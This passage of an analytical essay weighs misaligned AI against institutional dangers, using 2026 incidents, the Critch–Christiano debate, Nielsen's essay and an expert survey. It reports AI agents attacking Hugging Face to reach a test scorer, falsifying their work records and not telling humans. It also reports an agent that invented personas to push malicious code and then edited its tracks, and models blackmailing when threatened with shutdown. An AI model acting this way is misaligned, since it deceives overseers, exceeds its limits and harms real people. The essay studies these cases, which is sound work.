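METR looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. An agent could have several reasons.

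| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The third row comes closest to instrumental convergence. Two-thirds of these agents showed interest in gaining access or equipment that could be useful for many purposes. METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something valuable.

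The agents' attitude to their own survival fits the theory less well. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their run so that others could learn from the result, which a machine with a strong drive to survive would not do. But many of the volunteers had concluded that they would fail the test anyway, and one judged its prospects to be close to zero and called the sacrifice "rational". This behaviour matches Russell's example of the coffee machine, for which survival matters only as long as it helps to get the job done.

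The agents knew they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One declined to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to e-mail a real researcher for access to data. METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. In about 1,300 records of agents' work, it found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

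At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the records of their work, and about 7% managed to do so in small tests. They were trying to fool the scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. This is some evidence that they weren't plotting against their developers.

METR's account has unusual limits. The records were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was describing, and they did not have time to check the figures in the table carefully. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says that any important removals are noted in the report. The investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have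 done something worse in other circumstances.

### One hacking challenge, 122 times

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts at a hacking challenge by agents built on seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

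In ten runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test that affected or targeted real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

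This was aimed at people, unlike most of the deception in the Hugging Face attack. According to Scientific American, AISI called it in a technical report the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

The models behaved very differently from one another.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the test | Number of such actions |
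|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If the set-up alone explained the behaviour, we would expect it to be spread more evenly across models. The difference suggests that something about Mythos 5 also mattered, either its training or its greater ability. The comparison is rough because the numbers are small, most of the actions came from one connected series of events, and the instructions were faulty in only some runs.

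Those faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the test. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But in some runs, the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also admits that it never told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary. AISI still does not know when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far the agent believed they were part of a fictional exercise.

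### Faulty tests or learned goals

Critics can explain both incidents without invoking rogue AI. The organisations set impossible tasks, removed the usual filters and failed to watch what happened. The models then did as they were trained and kept trying to pass. One OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had in some cases been trained to work together, which may be why they accepted assignments from one another so readily. On this account, the remedy is better tests and supervision, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

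Proponents reply that the learned habit is the problem. OpenAI didn't want agents that would attack another company for a better test score, and nobody at AISI asked for invented people. If a school set an impossible exam and the pupils burgled the examiner's office, the exam would need correcting, but the school would also have learned that its pupils were willing to steal to pass.

The two explanations are compatible. If training gives an agent an aim that its developers did not intend, and the agent pursues it past clear limits, that aim is a misaligned goal in the sense used here, even if the aim is only to pass a test. The incidents are therefore strong evidence for the second premise in its modest form. They also support the first, since the agents worked for days towards distant results and divided the work among hundreds of copies. The evidence for the third premise is mixed, because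 the agents acquired access and login details but showed little concern for their own survival.

None of this shows that an AI would seek power over humanity. The agents' aims did not extend beyond the test, and most would presumably have stopped if they had passed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), which appeared the month before the incidents, argues that the evidence that AI would catastrophically resist being switched off is still far too thin. The July incidents add little to that evidence, because neither tested whether an agent would let its developer turn it off. A proponent would answer that an agent with a larger aim and more ability might behave the same way on a larger scale, which is a reasonable worry but an extrapolation.

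Anthropic's own assessment of its models was much less alarming. On 24 July 2026, the day before the misbehaviour in AISI's test began, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its new model, Claude Opus 5, repeated the company's judgement that an earlier model, Fable 5, posed "very low alignment risk". It added that Opus 5 showed no new worrying signs. Neither was the model that misbehaved in AISI's test, so the incident does not directly contradict the rating, but it does show that a good rating for one model implies little about another from the same company.

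A company that rates its own product has an interest in the result, and there are also technical reasons for caution. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, examines how Anthropic reached the same "very low" rating for a previous model. It finds that the reassurance sometimes goes further than the evidence, though it does not claim that the model was unsafe. Some of the tests may not measure what they are supposed to, and the model may behave better when it recognises a test. The AI systems that judged its behaviour were also very similar to one another, so adding more of them would not reveal any blind spot they share.

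Even an accurate rating would not settle the dispute. Carlsmith, Bostrom, and Yudkowsky and Soares mainly fear systems far more capable than these, and a model can be low-risk partly because it cannot yet do much damage. Critics can fairly complain that this makes the alignment view hard to test before it is too late. The best available tests are probably those AISI ran by accident, in which a capable agent has a real opportunity to break the rules and does not know that anyone is watching.

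## Whether the two dangers can be separated

The attack on Hugging Face had at least two causes: the habits that OpenAI's agents had learned and the company's faulty tests. If either had been missing, the attack would probably not have happened. If most AI catastrophes would have two such causes, it may make little sense to ask which danger is greater, because neither would usually be enough on its own.

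### A web of automated companies

In March 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published a LessWrong post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It contains several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, but no single person, company or machine is to blame.

In the first story, software firms sell an AI assistant that recommends more profitable business decisions, and managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that use it outperform the others, which have to adopt it to compete. The automated companies trade with one another in materials, construction and electricity, faster and faster, until they need nothing from companies run by people. They still sell goods very cheaply, so it is hard to prove in court that they are harming anyone. Their own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or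 only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended, and too necessary to daily life, to shut down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines can do without.

In Critch's second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, the banks keep up by automating themselves, while countries with strict rules fall behind countries with loose ones. People die out in every version. Critch concluded that competition drives the outcome regardless of who takes each step, and compared it to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea, added in a comment that the structure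 of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators, explains this kind of disaster better than the conduct of particular firms.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the AI systems in these stories are misaligned in the ordinary sense. He argued that shareholders want to be rich and stay alive, so an AI that served them would have no reason to value production for its own sake. It could join the same fast trade, build the same factories, and give the shareholders the proceeds. If oxygen were running out, it would tell the board and work as hard to secure air for the shareholders as to secure power for the factories. Christiano added that people already compete and trade, and that most of what they produce is still what people want.

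Critch replied by describing how a board could lose control of an AI chief executive that obeys it. At first the AI meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to hold fewer. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, and they tell it to carry on. Every board does the same, though each wishes the others would stop. Christiano was not persuaded. He thought an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the directors really want is a central example of misalignment.

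This dispute is partly about words. Christiano uses "intent alignment" in the sense given earlier, as he explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). But that definition doesn't settle whether Critch's AI chief executive is aligned, because the directors want both to keep up with their rivals and to stay alive, and they have only given orders about keeping up.

### How strong the competition would be

The two men also disagreed about competition between companies that cared only about growth and companies that also cared about people. Critch thought the first kind would win. Christiano thought they would win so slowly that it would hardly matter. He imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99% of income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.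 (If wealth simply grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the share falls by only about a third, which helps his case.) Keeping people alive and comfortable would cost far less than 4% of such an economy.

Critch accepted that the cost would be tiny in the long run, but thought a small advantage could be decisive early on. Suppose one country's most ruthless companies made it strong enough to threaten a neighbour. The neighbour might copy those companies to defend itself, and then neither country would have a reason to stop.

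Christiano's calculation assumes that owners get to keep what they own. He said that competition would most obviously do harm through insecure property rights or war between groups that save at different rates. Critch's story therefore withstands the objection best when it is about rival states, because a slightly poorer country may be conquered rather than just outsold.

Carl Shulman, a co-author of the race model described earlier, thought that governments would step in. The leading powers produce a large share of the world's output, and they have been willing to regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. If AI advisers were honest enough to warn leaders of their own deaths, governments would have the motive and the means to force a slowdown. Shulman thought competition was dangerous mainly because it leads people to give badly aligned AI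 too much freedom.

Another reader offered a counterexample in which no AI has a misaligned goal. Two countries let AI systems run their military bargaining, and both systems serve their governments but are worse at the job than anyone realises. Each commits to an automatic threat meant to deter the other. Something sets off the threats, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand irreversible decisions to such incompetent systems. The false report about the Chinese ship in 2026 partly supports the counterexample, because officers acted on the work of an AI that was bad at the job, though they could still call the aircraft back.

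### What Critch and Christiano conceded

Critch agreed to call the automated companies in his scenario misaligned, although he would have preferred "imperfectly aligned". He agreed that better alignment on any given date would help, and said repeatedly that he was not asking Christiano to stop working on it. He came closest to summarizing his view when he said that people were "failing to cooperate on alignment", and that solving the problem would take skill at both cooperation and alignment.

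Christiano agreed that the ability to cooperate matters in almost any story about extinction, and that a perfectly aligned AI would not automatically be good at bargaining. He conceded that commerce might not produce enough alignment, because many customers would be reasonably happy with a system that only appeared to do a good job. On AXRP he said he thinks mostly about alignment but can imagine AI going badly in other ways.

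Critch and Christiano still disagreed about where an extra researcher would do the most good. Critch expected technology companies to pay for alignment anyway, because they want products that follow instructions. He therefore preferred research on how AI systems and their owners could reach agreements. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment at the time, that a field is hard to expand quickly, and that AI might advance too fast for anyone to solve the problem at the last minute.

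Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, compared Critch's story, which seemed to be about failed cooperation, with a similar one by Christiano, which seemed to be about failed alignment. Shah thought that each story needed both failures and would stop being plausible if people fixed either one, and Critch agreed.

### Why the two shares add up to more than the whole

If Shah is right about many catastrophes, nobody can divide the risk neatly between the two causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 13%. Eight of those percentage points come from catastrophes that need both causes, such as a company rushing out a scheming AI to beat a rival. Three come from catastrophes that need only bad institutional incentives, such as a president seizing power with obedient robots. The other two come from catastrophes that need only misaligned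 goals, such as a careful developer without competitors making a fatal mistake.

| What the catastrophe needs | Risk now | Risk left if institutions had no bad incentives | Risk left if no AI had misaligned goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad institutional incentives only | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Misaligned goals only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 2 | 3 |

Removing the bad incentives lowers the risk by 11 of its 13 points, or 85%, and removing the misaligned goals lowers it by 10, or 77%. The two reductions add up to 21 points because eight points depend on both causes and are counted twice. A critic of the AI companies who says that 85% of the risk depends on institutions and an alignment researcher who says that 77% depends on misaligned goals can therefore both be right, and neither figure implies that the other cause accounts for only the remainder.

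How much each fix reduces the risk also depends on which comes first. Perfect alignment lowers the risk by only two more points once institutions are fixed, and perfect institutions lower it by only three more once alignment is fixed.

In the 2021 discussion, Critch mentioned the *Shapley value*, a standard method from game theory for dividing credit in such cases. It averages each cause's contribution over every possible order of the causes. Institutions save 11 points if they come first and 3 if they come second, an average of 7, while alignment saves 10 or 2, an average of 6. The averages add up to 13, but they split the eight shared points equally, and someone who split them differently would not be making a factual mistake.

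Nobody is likely to remove either cause completely, but the benefits of partial remedies overlap too. Halving the first cause lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5.5 points, and halving the second lowers it by 5. If the two efforts are independent, doing both lowers it by 8.5 points rather than 10.5, because adding the separate reductions counts every catastrophe that needs both causes as prevented, when a quarter of them would still happen.

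All of these sums assume that removing one cause leaves the other as it was. There are at least three reasons to doubt that.

### How each danger can feed the other

Competition can cause misalignment. A developer in a race has less time to learn what its AI has learned, and more reason to release the system before finding out. Critch, Christiano and Shulman came closer to agreeing on this link than on any other.

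Institutions might also teach AI bad behaviour more directly. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, discuss simulated tests in which language models resorted to blackmail when threatened with shutdown or when their goals conflicted. They argue that the models learned such tactics from the human record, which is full of ultimatums, unequal treaties and contracts that one side could not refuse. They see blackmail as an extreme form of ordinary bargaining, which further training makes less likely but does not eliminate.

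This may explain where the tactics come from, but it does not mean anyone intended them, so an AI that blackmailed its developers would still have a misaligned goal in the sense used here. It also does not explain why one model in AISI's hacking test misbehaved far more often than the others, since all of them had presumably learned from enormous amounts of human writing.

The scale of the harm also links the two dangers. Nesov, a commenter on LessWrong, argued in 2024 that misuse threatens extinction only when AI is very powerful, and that by then the AI's own aims matter too. Someone planning to conquer the world with an army of machines would need to trust them. Nesov added that misuse becomes the important problem if alignment is easy, but that preventing misuse will not save anyone if alignment is hard.

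The argument works well for a robot army, which has to act on its own for months, but less well for advice. If a cult needs an AI only to explain how to make a weapon, the AI can answer one set of questions and play no further part. The victims would be harmed even if the AI would later have turned on its owners.

The third link is that success at alignment makes the institutional danger worse, because an obedient AI is easier to sell and easier to trust with power. Suppose that in the example above, perfect alignment led companies and armies to adopt AI so quickly that the risk from institutions alone rose from three points to seven. Perfect alignment would then lower the total risk by six points instead of ten.

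### Nielsen's argument that power matters more than control

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, gives the fullest version of the third link in his essay *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). He published it in April 2025 and answered his critics in a postscript that June.

He asks readers to assume that people have built a superintelligence that can act in the physical world. It would greatly speed up science, and it might discover a *recipe for ruin*, his term for a technology that is cheap, easy to use and able to kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one today. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that immune systems might not recognise because their molecules are mirror images of natural ones. Some scientists who had been working towards mirror life publicly abandoned the work because the danger convinced them. Bostrom's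 *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that some such civilisation-ending technology is possible, though his version does not require it to be cheap.

If a recipe for ruin existed, somebody might use it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, tried in the 1990s to bring about the apocalypse its leaders had predicted. It made nerve gas and worked on biological weapons, but its attacks had limited success. An AI might give such groups the competence they have mostly lacked.

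Nielsen doubts that an aligned AI's refusals to help people do harm would hold for long. The same knowledge often does both good and harm, and he gives the example of quantum mechanics, which led to much of modern medicine and to nuclear weapons. Somebody has to decide which truths an AI should withhold, and armed forces and many open-source developers would not accept a limit designed for consumers. Safeguards can also be cheap to remove. Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues found in 2023 that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Nielsen thinks unrestricted systems will always be easier to build, because "understand the world" is a clear target, whereas people have to keep renegotiating what counts as safe.

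Nielsen concludes that the power AI confers matters more than who holds it. A recipe for ruin would be just as deadly if an obedient AI gave it to a cult as if a rogue AI used it. He believes that focusing on rogue AI has caused two mistakes. People who find rogue AI implausible dismiss the whole risk, and people who find it plausible work on alignment and assume they are making superintelligence safe.

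His objection to their work is economic. He calls alignment "market-supplied safety", meaning that companies will pay for it anyway because customers want AI that behaves. His main example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a method that Christiano helped to develop. People compare a model's answers, and training rewards the model for the kind they prefer. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but this method made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. ChatGPT's success then helped to start an expensive race towards superintelligence, so a technique meant to make AI safer may have brought the danger closer.

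Markets pay much less for laws, new institutions or defences against pandemics, because the benefits go to everybody. Nielsen therefore thinks that an additional person should nearly always work on those, or on a pause or slowdown, rather than on alignment. In the postscript he compares alignment to a swimmer's arms. An Olympic hopeful with weak arms should strengthen them, but one who did nothing else would become a worse swimmer. He also says that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have probably made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

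Nielsen does not quite hold the institutional view. In his main scenario, a small cult with no shareholders or army causes the harm, and the danger would remain even if every large institution behaved well. But if he is right, alignment alone cannot make anyone safe, a conclusion the institutional view also depends on.

### Replies to Nielsen

Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, pointed out that a single AI might come to dominate the world. Everything would then depend on that AI's goals, so alignment would be the goal after all. Nielsen answered that even then alignment would be a means to safety, and one that companies already pay for. He suspected that alignment research had brought a dominant AI nearer while making it less likely that only one would emerge, but admitted that the question was very complicated. Byrnes's reply depends on one system being likely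 to pull far ahead of the rest, so it is weak if several developers stay as close together as they were in 2026.

A different reply, drawn from Christiano's 2021 concession, is that the market pays for AI that seems obedient. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to want its agents to stay within their limits, but in July 2026 hundreds of them did not. So the market produces some alignment, but apparently not enough for agents with real opportunities to break the rules. This undermines Nielsen's advice more than his historical account. Human feedback probably did speed up the race, but nobody can say by how much, because another method might have made chatbots saleable a year or two later.

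A more general reply is that societies learn to live with dangerous technologies. Nielsen takes this seriously and offers the example of fire, which anyone can start for free. In 2014 Americans spent an estimated $273 billion on protection against fire, about five times the $55 billion they lost to it. But those defences took thousands of years to develop, and fires stay local. A recipe for ruin would leave no chance to try again, and Nielsen fears that science will speed up faster than governments can.

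Aligned AI might help build defences against attackers, but the defenders would need good AI before the attackers had it, or at least enough time to use it.

### AI that refuses, and who chooses its values

Nielsen's argument and the fear of AI-assisted coups both depend on an AI that does whatever its user says. Developers could instead train AI to refuse seriously harmful orders, including orders from its owner. Such a system would refuse to help a cult, and would restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials have provided by refusing to take part in coups. It would not count as misaligned here, even if the person giving the order objected, because its developers meant it to refuse.

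Alignment research could reduce both dangers if it led to AI that refuses orders from governments or from executives of the company that built it. Companies have little commercial reason to build such AI, so the market is unlikely to provide it. Nielsen's economic argument would therefore be a reason to favour this research.

His point about proliferation still applies. A model's refusals restrain only the people who use that model, and someone with the weights may be able to train them away. Refusals will give real protection only while the most capable models are few and well guarded.

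Someone also has to decide what an AI refuses. Sornette and colleagues argue that a universally moral AI is an ill-defined idea, because human morality varies between cultures, situations and periods. If a handful of people at one company write the rules, their blind spots could spread to everyone who relies on the system. This is a serious objection to giving an AI a complete moral code, but a weaker objection to a short list of prohibitions, since hardly anybody thinks an AI should help start a pandemic.

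Even a short list of orders that an AI must refuse can be controversial. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over only two limits, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Whether or not the limits were wise, a private company was deciding which orders an elected government's AI would follow. It would be more legitimate for a legislature to write and publish the list. That would protect people well against criminals and over-ambitious executives, but less well against a government with a loyal majority in the legislature, which could remove a limit before giving the orders it prohibited.

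### Remedies that help with both dangers, and remedies that conflict

Policymakers may not need to know which danger is greater, because several remedies reduce both. But other remedies reduce one danger and may worsen the other.

| Remedy | Effect on the danger from misaligned goals | Effect on the danger from institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Can find faults that the developer missed | Can expose skipped tests and hidden loyalties |
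| Liability for harm | Gives developers a reason to look for faults | Makes a reckless release more expensive |
| Slower development | Leaves more time to study each system | Leaves more time to pass laws and build defences |
| One central AI project | Reduces racing | Gives a few people control of the most powerful AI |
| Open release of weights | Lets anyone test the model, but nobody can recall it | Breaks up monopolies, but lets anyone remove the safeguards |
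| Training for strict obedience | Makes AI less likely to resist correction | Removes the protection that refusals give |

The remedies in the first three rows work even if nobody knows which danger caused the problem. An auditor who found that a model cheats in tests could stop its release without knowing whether the cause was a hurried manager or an unlucky training run. Liability is limited, as described earlier, because no company could pay for a catastrophe. Slowing down helps with both dangers only if it covers systems that companies use internally. Otherwise, developers would keep their most powerful AI to themselves for longer.

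A central project would remove the competition between its members, which causes the harm in Critch's story. But it would also create the exclusive access that makes a coup easier, and rival countries might start their own projects in response. Nielsen suggests testing AI safety work by whether it makes the AI companies more powerful or builds up capacity elsewhere in society. A central project fails this test unless courts, legislators and several independent bodies share control from the start.

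Antitrust law presents a similar conflict. It is usually a remedy for concentrated power, but Critch named it as one reason the boards in his story cannot agree to slow down, since companies that coordinate may be breaking the law. Governments could exempt safety agreements. But a broad exemption would also let the largest companies coordinate for other purposes, so a regulator would have to approve each agreement and publish its terms.

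Nielsen is torn over open weights. His essay relies on Esvelt's result, which implies that releasing a capable model's weights spreads dangerous abilities however good its safeguards are. Yet he writes in a footnote to the postscript that he is somewhat reluctantly in favour of open models at the frontier, because outsiders can test them harder and more openly than companies let them test closed ones. Independent testers could get most of that benefit if the law gave them full access to closed models. But people who fear monopoly favour open weights mainly because they spread power more widely, and testing access would not do that.

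The conflict over obedience may be easier to reduce than it looks, because obeying an order to stop is different from obeying an order to do harm. Developers could train an AI always to accept being switched off or corrected, but to refuse to help with a massacre or a coup. It would be no harder to control than a strictly obedient system, except that nobody could make it an accomplice. Accepting correction is the weak point, because a plotter in charge of the company could have the AI retrained until it no longer refused. A developer could make that harder by requiring several people, including someone outside the company, to approve any retraining that removes a refusal.

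## What "larger" means and what experts estimate

A government with $1 billion to spend on AI safety could pay for research on misaligned goals or for inspectors who check how the army uses AI. It would probably want to start with the larger danger. But "larger" can mean at least five things, and a danger can be larger in one sense and smaller in another.

### Five senses of "larger"

One danger can be larger than another because it is more probable or because it would kill more people. Armies that use AI will almost certainly make more fatal mistakes, while a misaligned superintelligence may never exist. But a coup with obedient robots might kill thousands of people, whereas an AI that had no use for people might kill everyone.

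A danger that comes *sooner* leaves less time to prepare, so it may deserve attention first even if it is smaller in other ways. An early disaster can also affect later dangers. For instance, a war over Taiwan might destroy the chip factories that companies would need to build a superintelligence.

Some dangers are *harder to reverse*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people might live in comfort but never regain their influence. A less deadly disaster can be harder to reverse. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be far deadlier than a dictatorship that killed ten thousand, but the pandemic's survivors could rebuild, while the dictatorship's subjects could not if AI kept it in power for ever.

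Finally, a danger can be *more reducible*, meaning that the next unit of effort would lower it more. Suppose one danger has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and another has a 3% chance, and the next $1 billion could lower either the 10% to 9.9% or the 3% to 2.5%. Spending the money on the less likely danger would do five times as much good. This can happen when few people have worked on a problem, so cheap ideas remain untried. Nielsen's advice against working on alignment is about this sense of "larger". He could be right about where an extra researcher would help most even if misaligned goals were more likely than anything else to kill everyone.

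### How two dangers can change places

The ranking can also depend on how many deaths count as a catastrophe. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities that each danger will kill at least a given number of people over the same period.

| Deaths | Institutions using obedient AI | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 10% | 3% |
| At least 800 million, about a tenth of humanity | 2% | 2% |
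| Everyone | 0.1% | 1% |

Institutions are more than three times as likely as misaligned AI to kill a million people, but misaligned AI is ten times as likely to cause extinction. This is because only one in a hundred of the institutional disasters kills everyone, compared with one in three of those caused by misaligned AI.

Comparing the average number of deaths avoids choosing a threshold. Suppose disasters in the first row but not the second kill 10 million people on average, those in the second row that leave survivors kill 2 billion, and extinction kills 8 billion. Institutions would then cause about 47 million deaths on average, and misaligned AI about 100 million. But this comparison ignores disasters that kill few people and last for ever. If institutions also had a separate 1% chance of creating a permanent dictatorship without mass killing, their chance of causing an existential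 catastrophe would rise to 1.1%, slightly above the 1% for misaligned AI.

Much therefore depends on how often a terrible disaster would become permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki give reasons to think that extinction would be rare even after a global disaster, because people live in many places under different conditions and some could adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would intervene in time, survive or recover. The war between nuclear powers that Johnstone describes could kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction.

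People who think misaligned goals are the greater danger also have to explain how AI could kill everyone, since an AI that wrecked the world's power grids would still leave survivors. They can answer that a superintelligence, unlike a war, might never stop taking the resources those survivors needed.

### What 272 experts estimated

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, June 2026) compared 24 AI risks by surveying 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

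The experts estimated how much harm each risk would cause over the five years to late 2030. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so an expert who put 15 points on the top level was estimating a 15% chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of another kind, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

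They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they already do but add no safeguards specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they also make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These estimates are the most relevant to the dispute.

| Risk | Experts who knew the field | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
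|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues write that mitigations lowered the estimate for misalignment by eight points, to 9%, and the 17% figure is the sum of those two numbers. They call racing "competitive dynamics".

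Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference, because the risks are probably connected and the experts did not estimate their combined probability.

All 272 experts could also name up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives 18% for misalignment, but that figure needs some caution because the article lists fraud, not weapons and cyberattacks, as the top concern. If 18% is right, about 64 experts chose power centralisation and 49 chose misalignment.

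### Why the estimates do not settle the order

The estimates for power centralisation, misalignment and competitive dynamics are too close together to rank. The interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, which includes the estimates for the other two. Experts gave estimates only for fields they knew, so different people rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially worried about their own fields, so a one-point gap could reflect who answered.

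An average can also hide disagreement, since a panel averages 17% whether everyone says 17% or half say 2% and half say 32%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. One panellist thought the harm would come from human values that models absorb rather than from the models' own goals.

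The categories do not match the two views either. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and accidents. If a company rushed out a scheming AI to beat a rival, an expert could reasonably count the resulting disaster under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities or misalignment. Adding up the rows that mention institutions would therefore prove little.

The threshold for a catastrophe is also low. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so a disaster that expensive would count, and so would the end of humanity. The study's question is therefore closest to the top row of the invented table, where someone who holds the alignment view might expect institutions to be ahead. Saeri and colleagues admit that their scale may put unequal harms on the same level. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with more than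 100 million deaths rather than with one million.

A five-year horizon gives more weight to dangers that already exist. Suppose institutions have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year from 2027, while misaligned AI has no chance before 2032 and a 3% chance each year from then on. By the end of 2031, the total chance is about 5% for institutions and zero for misaligned AI. By the end of 2041, it is 14% for institutions and 26% for misaligned AI. An expert who believed this would still have told Saeri and colleagues that institutions were the greater danger.

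The experts also completed the survey before the events of 2026. One of them doubted that any AI tool was advanced enough yet to create its own goals. Eight months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to pursue an aim OpenAI had not intended. The school strike in Minab and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic happened the same year. A new survey might therefore produce higher estimates for both dangers, though their order might not change.

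The second scenario seems to offer evidence about which danger can be reduced more. Mitigations lowered the estimate for competitive dynamics by 58%, for misalignment by nearly half and for power centralisation by 39%. One panellist called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often in the best position to profit from it. The research team's summary, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore suggests competition policy and labour protections as well as technical safeguards.

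But the scenario did not specify which measures governments would take or how much those measures would cost, so experts may have imagined different policies. A government could not use the answers to estimate what spending another $1 billion would achieve. Saeri and colleagues say they did not study how easy each risk would be to reduce.

The study is still useful evidence that neither danger is obviously much larger than the other before 2030. People who had studied these risks gave similar estimates for misaligned AI, racing and concentrated power, and all three were high enough to justify action.

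### Forecasts about extinction

Estimates are much lower when the threshold is higher. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with forecasting tournaments in which estimates of the chance that AI would cause at least 800 million deaths by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The difference also reflects who was asked, because experts on a subject often give higher chances of extreme outcomes than *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. Superforecasters may be better calibrated, but their record comes mostly from ordinary events, and nobody has a record of predicting human extinction.

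In one of these contests, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at roughly 3%. Extinction is the threshold that matters most to people who hold the alignment view, but the estimate is not broken down by who or what would be to blame. It could include both a superintelligence taking over and a cult using an obedient system to design a pathogen.

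The philosopher Toby Ord separated some of the causes in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten for misaligned AI, one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in a thousand for nuclear war. His figure for nuclear war is low because he thought humanity would very probably recover from one, even if it killed many people. Nuclear war would have ranked much higher if the threshold had been a million deaths.

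Ord's numbers support the alignment view, but they are one person's judgement, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. He gave no separate figure for the risk of rulers or companies using obedient AI to take permanent control. That omission matters because Davidson and colleagues, and Drago and Laine, made their detailed arguments about this danger only later.

To decide between the two views, researchers would need to ask the same experts about both dangers, with the same threshold and end date. They would also need to ask whether the AI responsible was doing what its operators wanted, and whether the disaster would still have happened without competition or other bad incentives. Otherwise, an expert who expected a rushed company to lose control of its AI could not answer accurately.

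### Whether fear of extinction distracts from present harms

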